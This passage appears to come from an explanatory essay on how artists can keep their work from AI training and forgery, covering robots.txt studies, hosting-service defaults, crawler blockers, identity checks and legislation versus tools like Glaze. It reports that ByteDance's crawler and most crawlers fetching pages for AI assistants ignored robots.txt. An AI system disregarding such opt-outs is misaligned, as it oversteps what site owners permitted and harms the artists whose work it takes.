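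Liu and colleagues ran tests on their own websites and found that most large AI companies' crawlers obeyed robots.txt, including those OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to collect training data. ByteDance's did not, and neither did most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants. So the artists who distrusted AI companies were partly wrong, at least at the time of the tests.

The bigger obstacle was that many artists did not know about robots.txt or could not edit it. About 59% had never heard of it. Liu and colleagues also found that more than three-quarters of 1,182 artists' websites used one of eight hosting services. Of those services, only the paid version of Wix let artists edit the file freely. Squarespace offered a switch to refuse AI crawlers, which 17% of the artists there had turned on, and Carbonmade refused some AI crawlers by default. Changing a hosting company's default setting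 could therefore protect more artists than trying to teach each of them about crawlers.

Websites can also block crawlers instead of asking them to stay away. Liu and colleagues found that blocking services such as Cloudflare's gave stronger protection, but the services' lists of crawlers were incomplete and could not stop AI training by Google or Meta. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Gautam Kamath suggested a similar tool, Kudurru, though the magazine cautioned that such blockers do not always work. None of these measures prevents a forger from saving 20 pictures by hand.

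*BlurGuard* proposes, but does not test, having AI companies check who users are before giving them access to a photo editor. This would put the safeguard in the model, where a company can update it, but it would not cover open models that people run on their own computers.

Large publishers can also sell access, but individual artists have much less to bargain with. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular websites removed rules that had blocked OpenAI's training crawler, and Liu and colleagues found that many of these sites belonged to publishers with licensing deals.

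Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see legislation as users' only hope against face recognition, and Shan and colleagues describe Glaze as partial protection until legal and regulatory efforts take effect, so the two sides disagree mostly about what people should do in the meantime. A law could require a company to delete photos it has already collected, which no software update can do. But such a law would be harder to enforce against an anonymous forger in another country, and Shan and colleagues expected legal action to take years.
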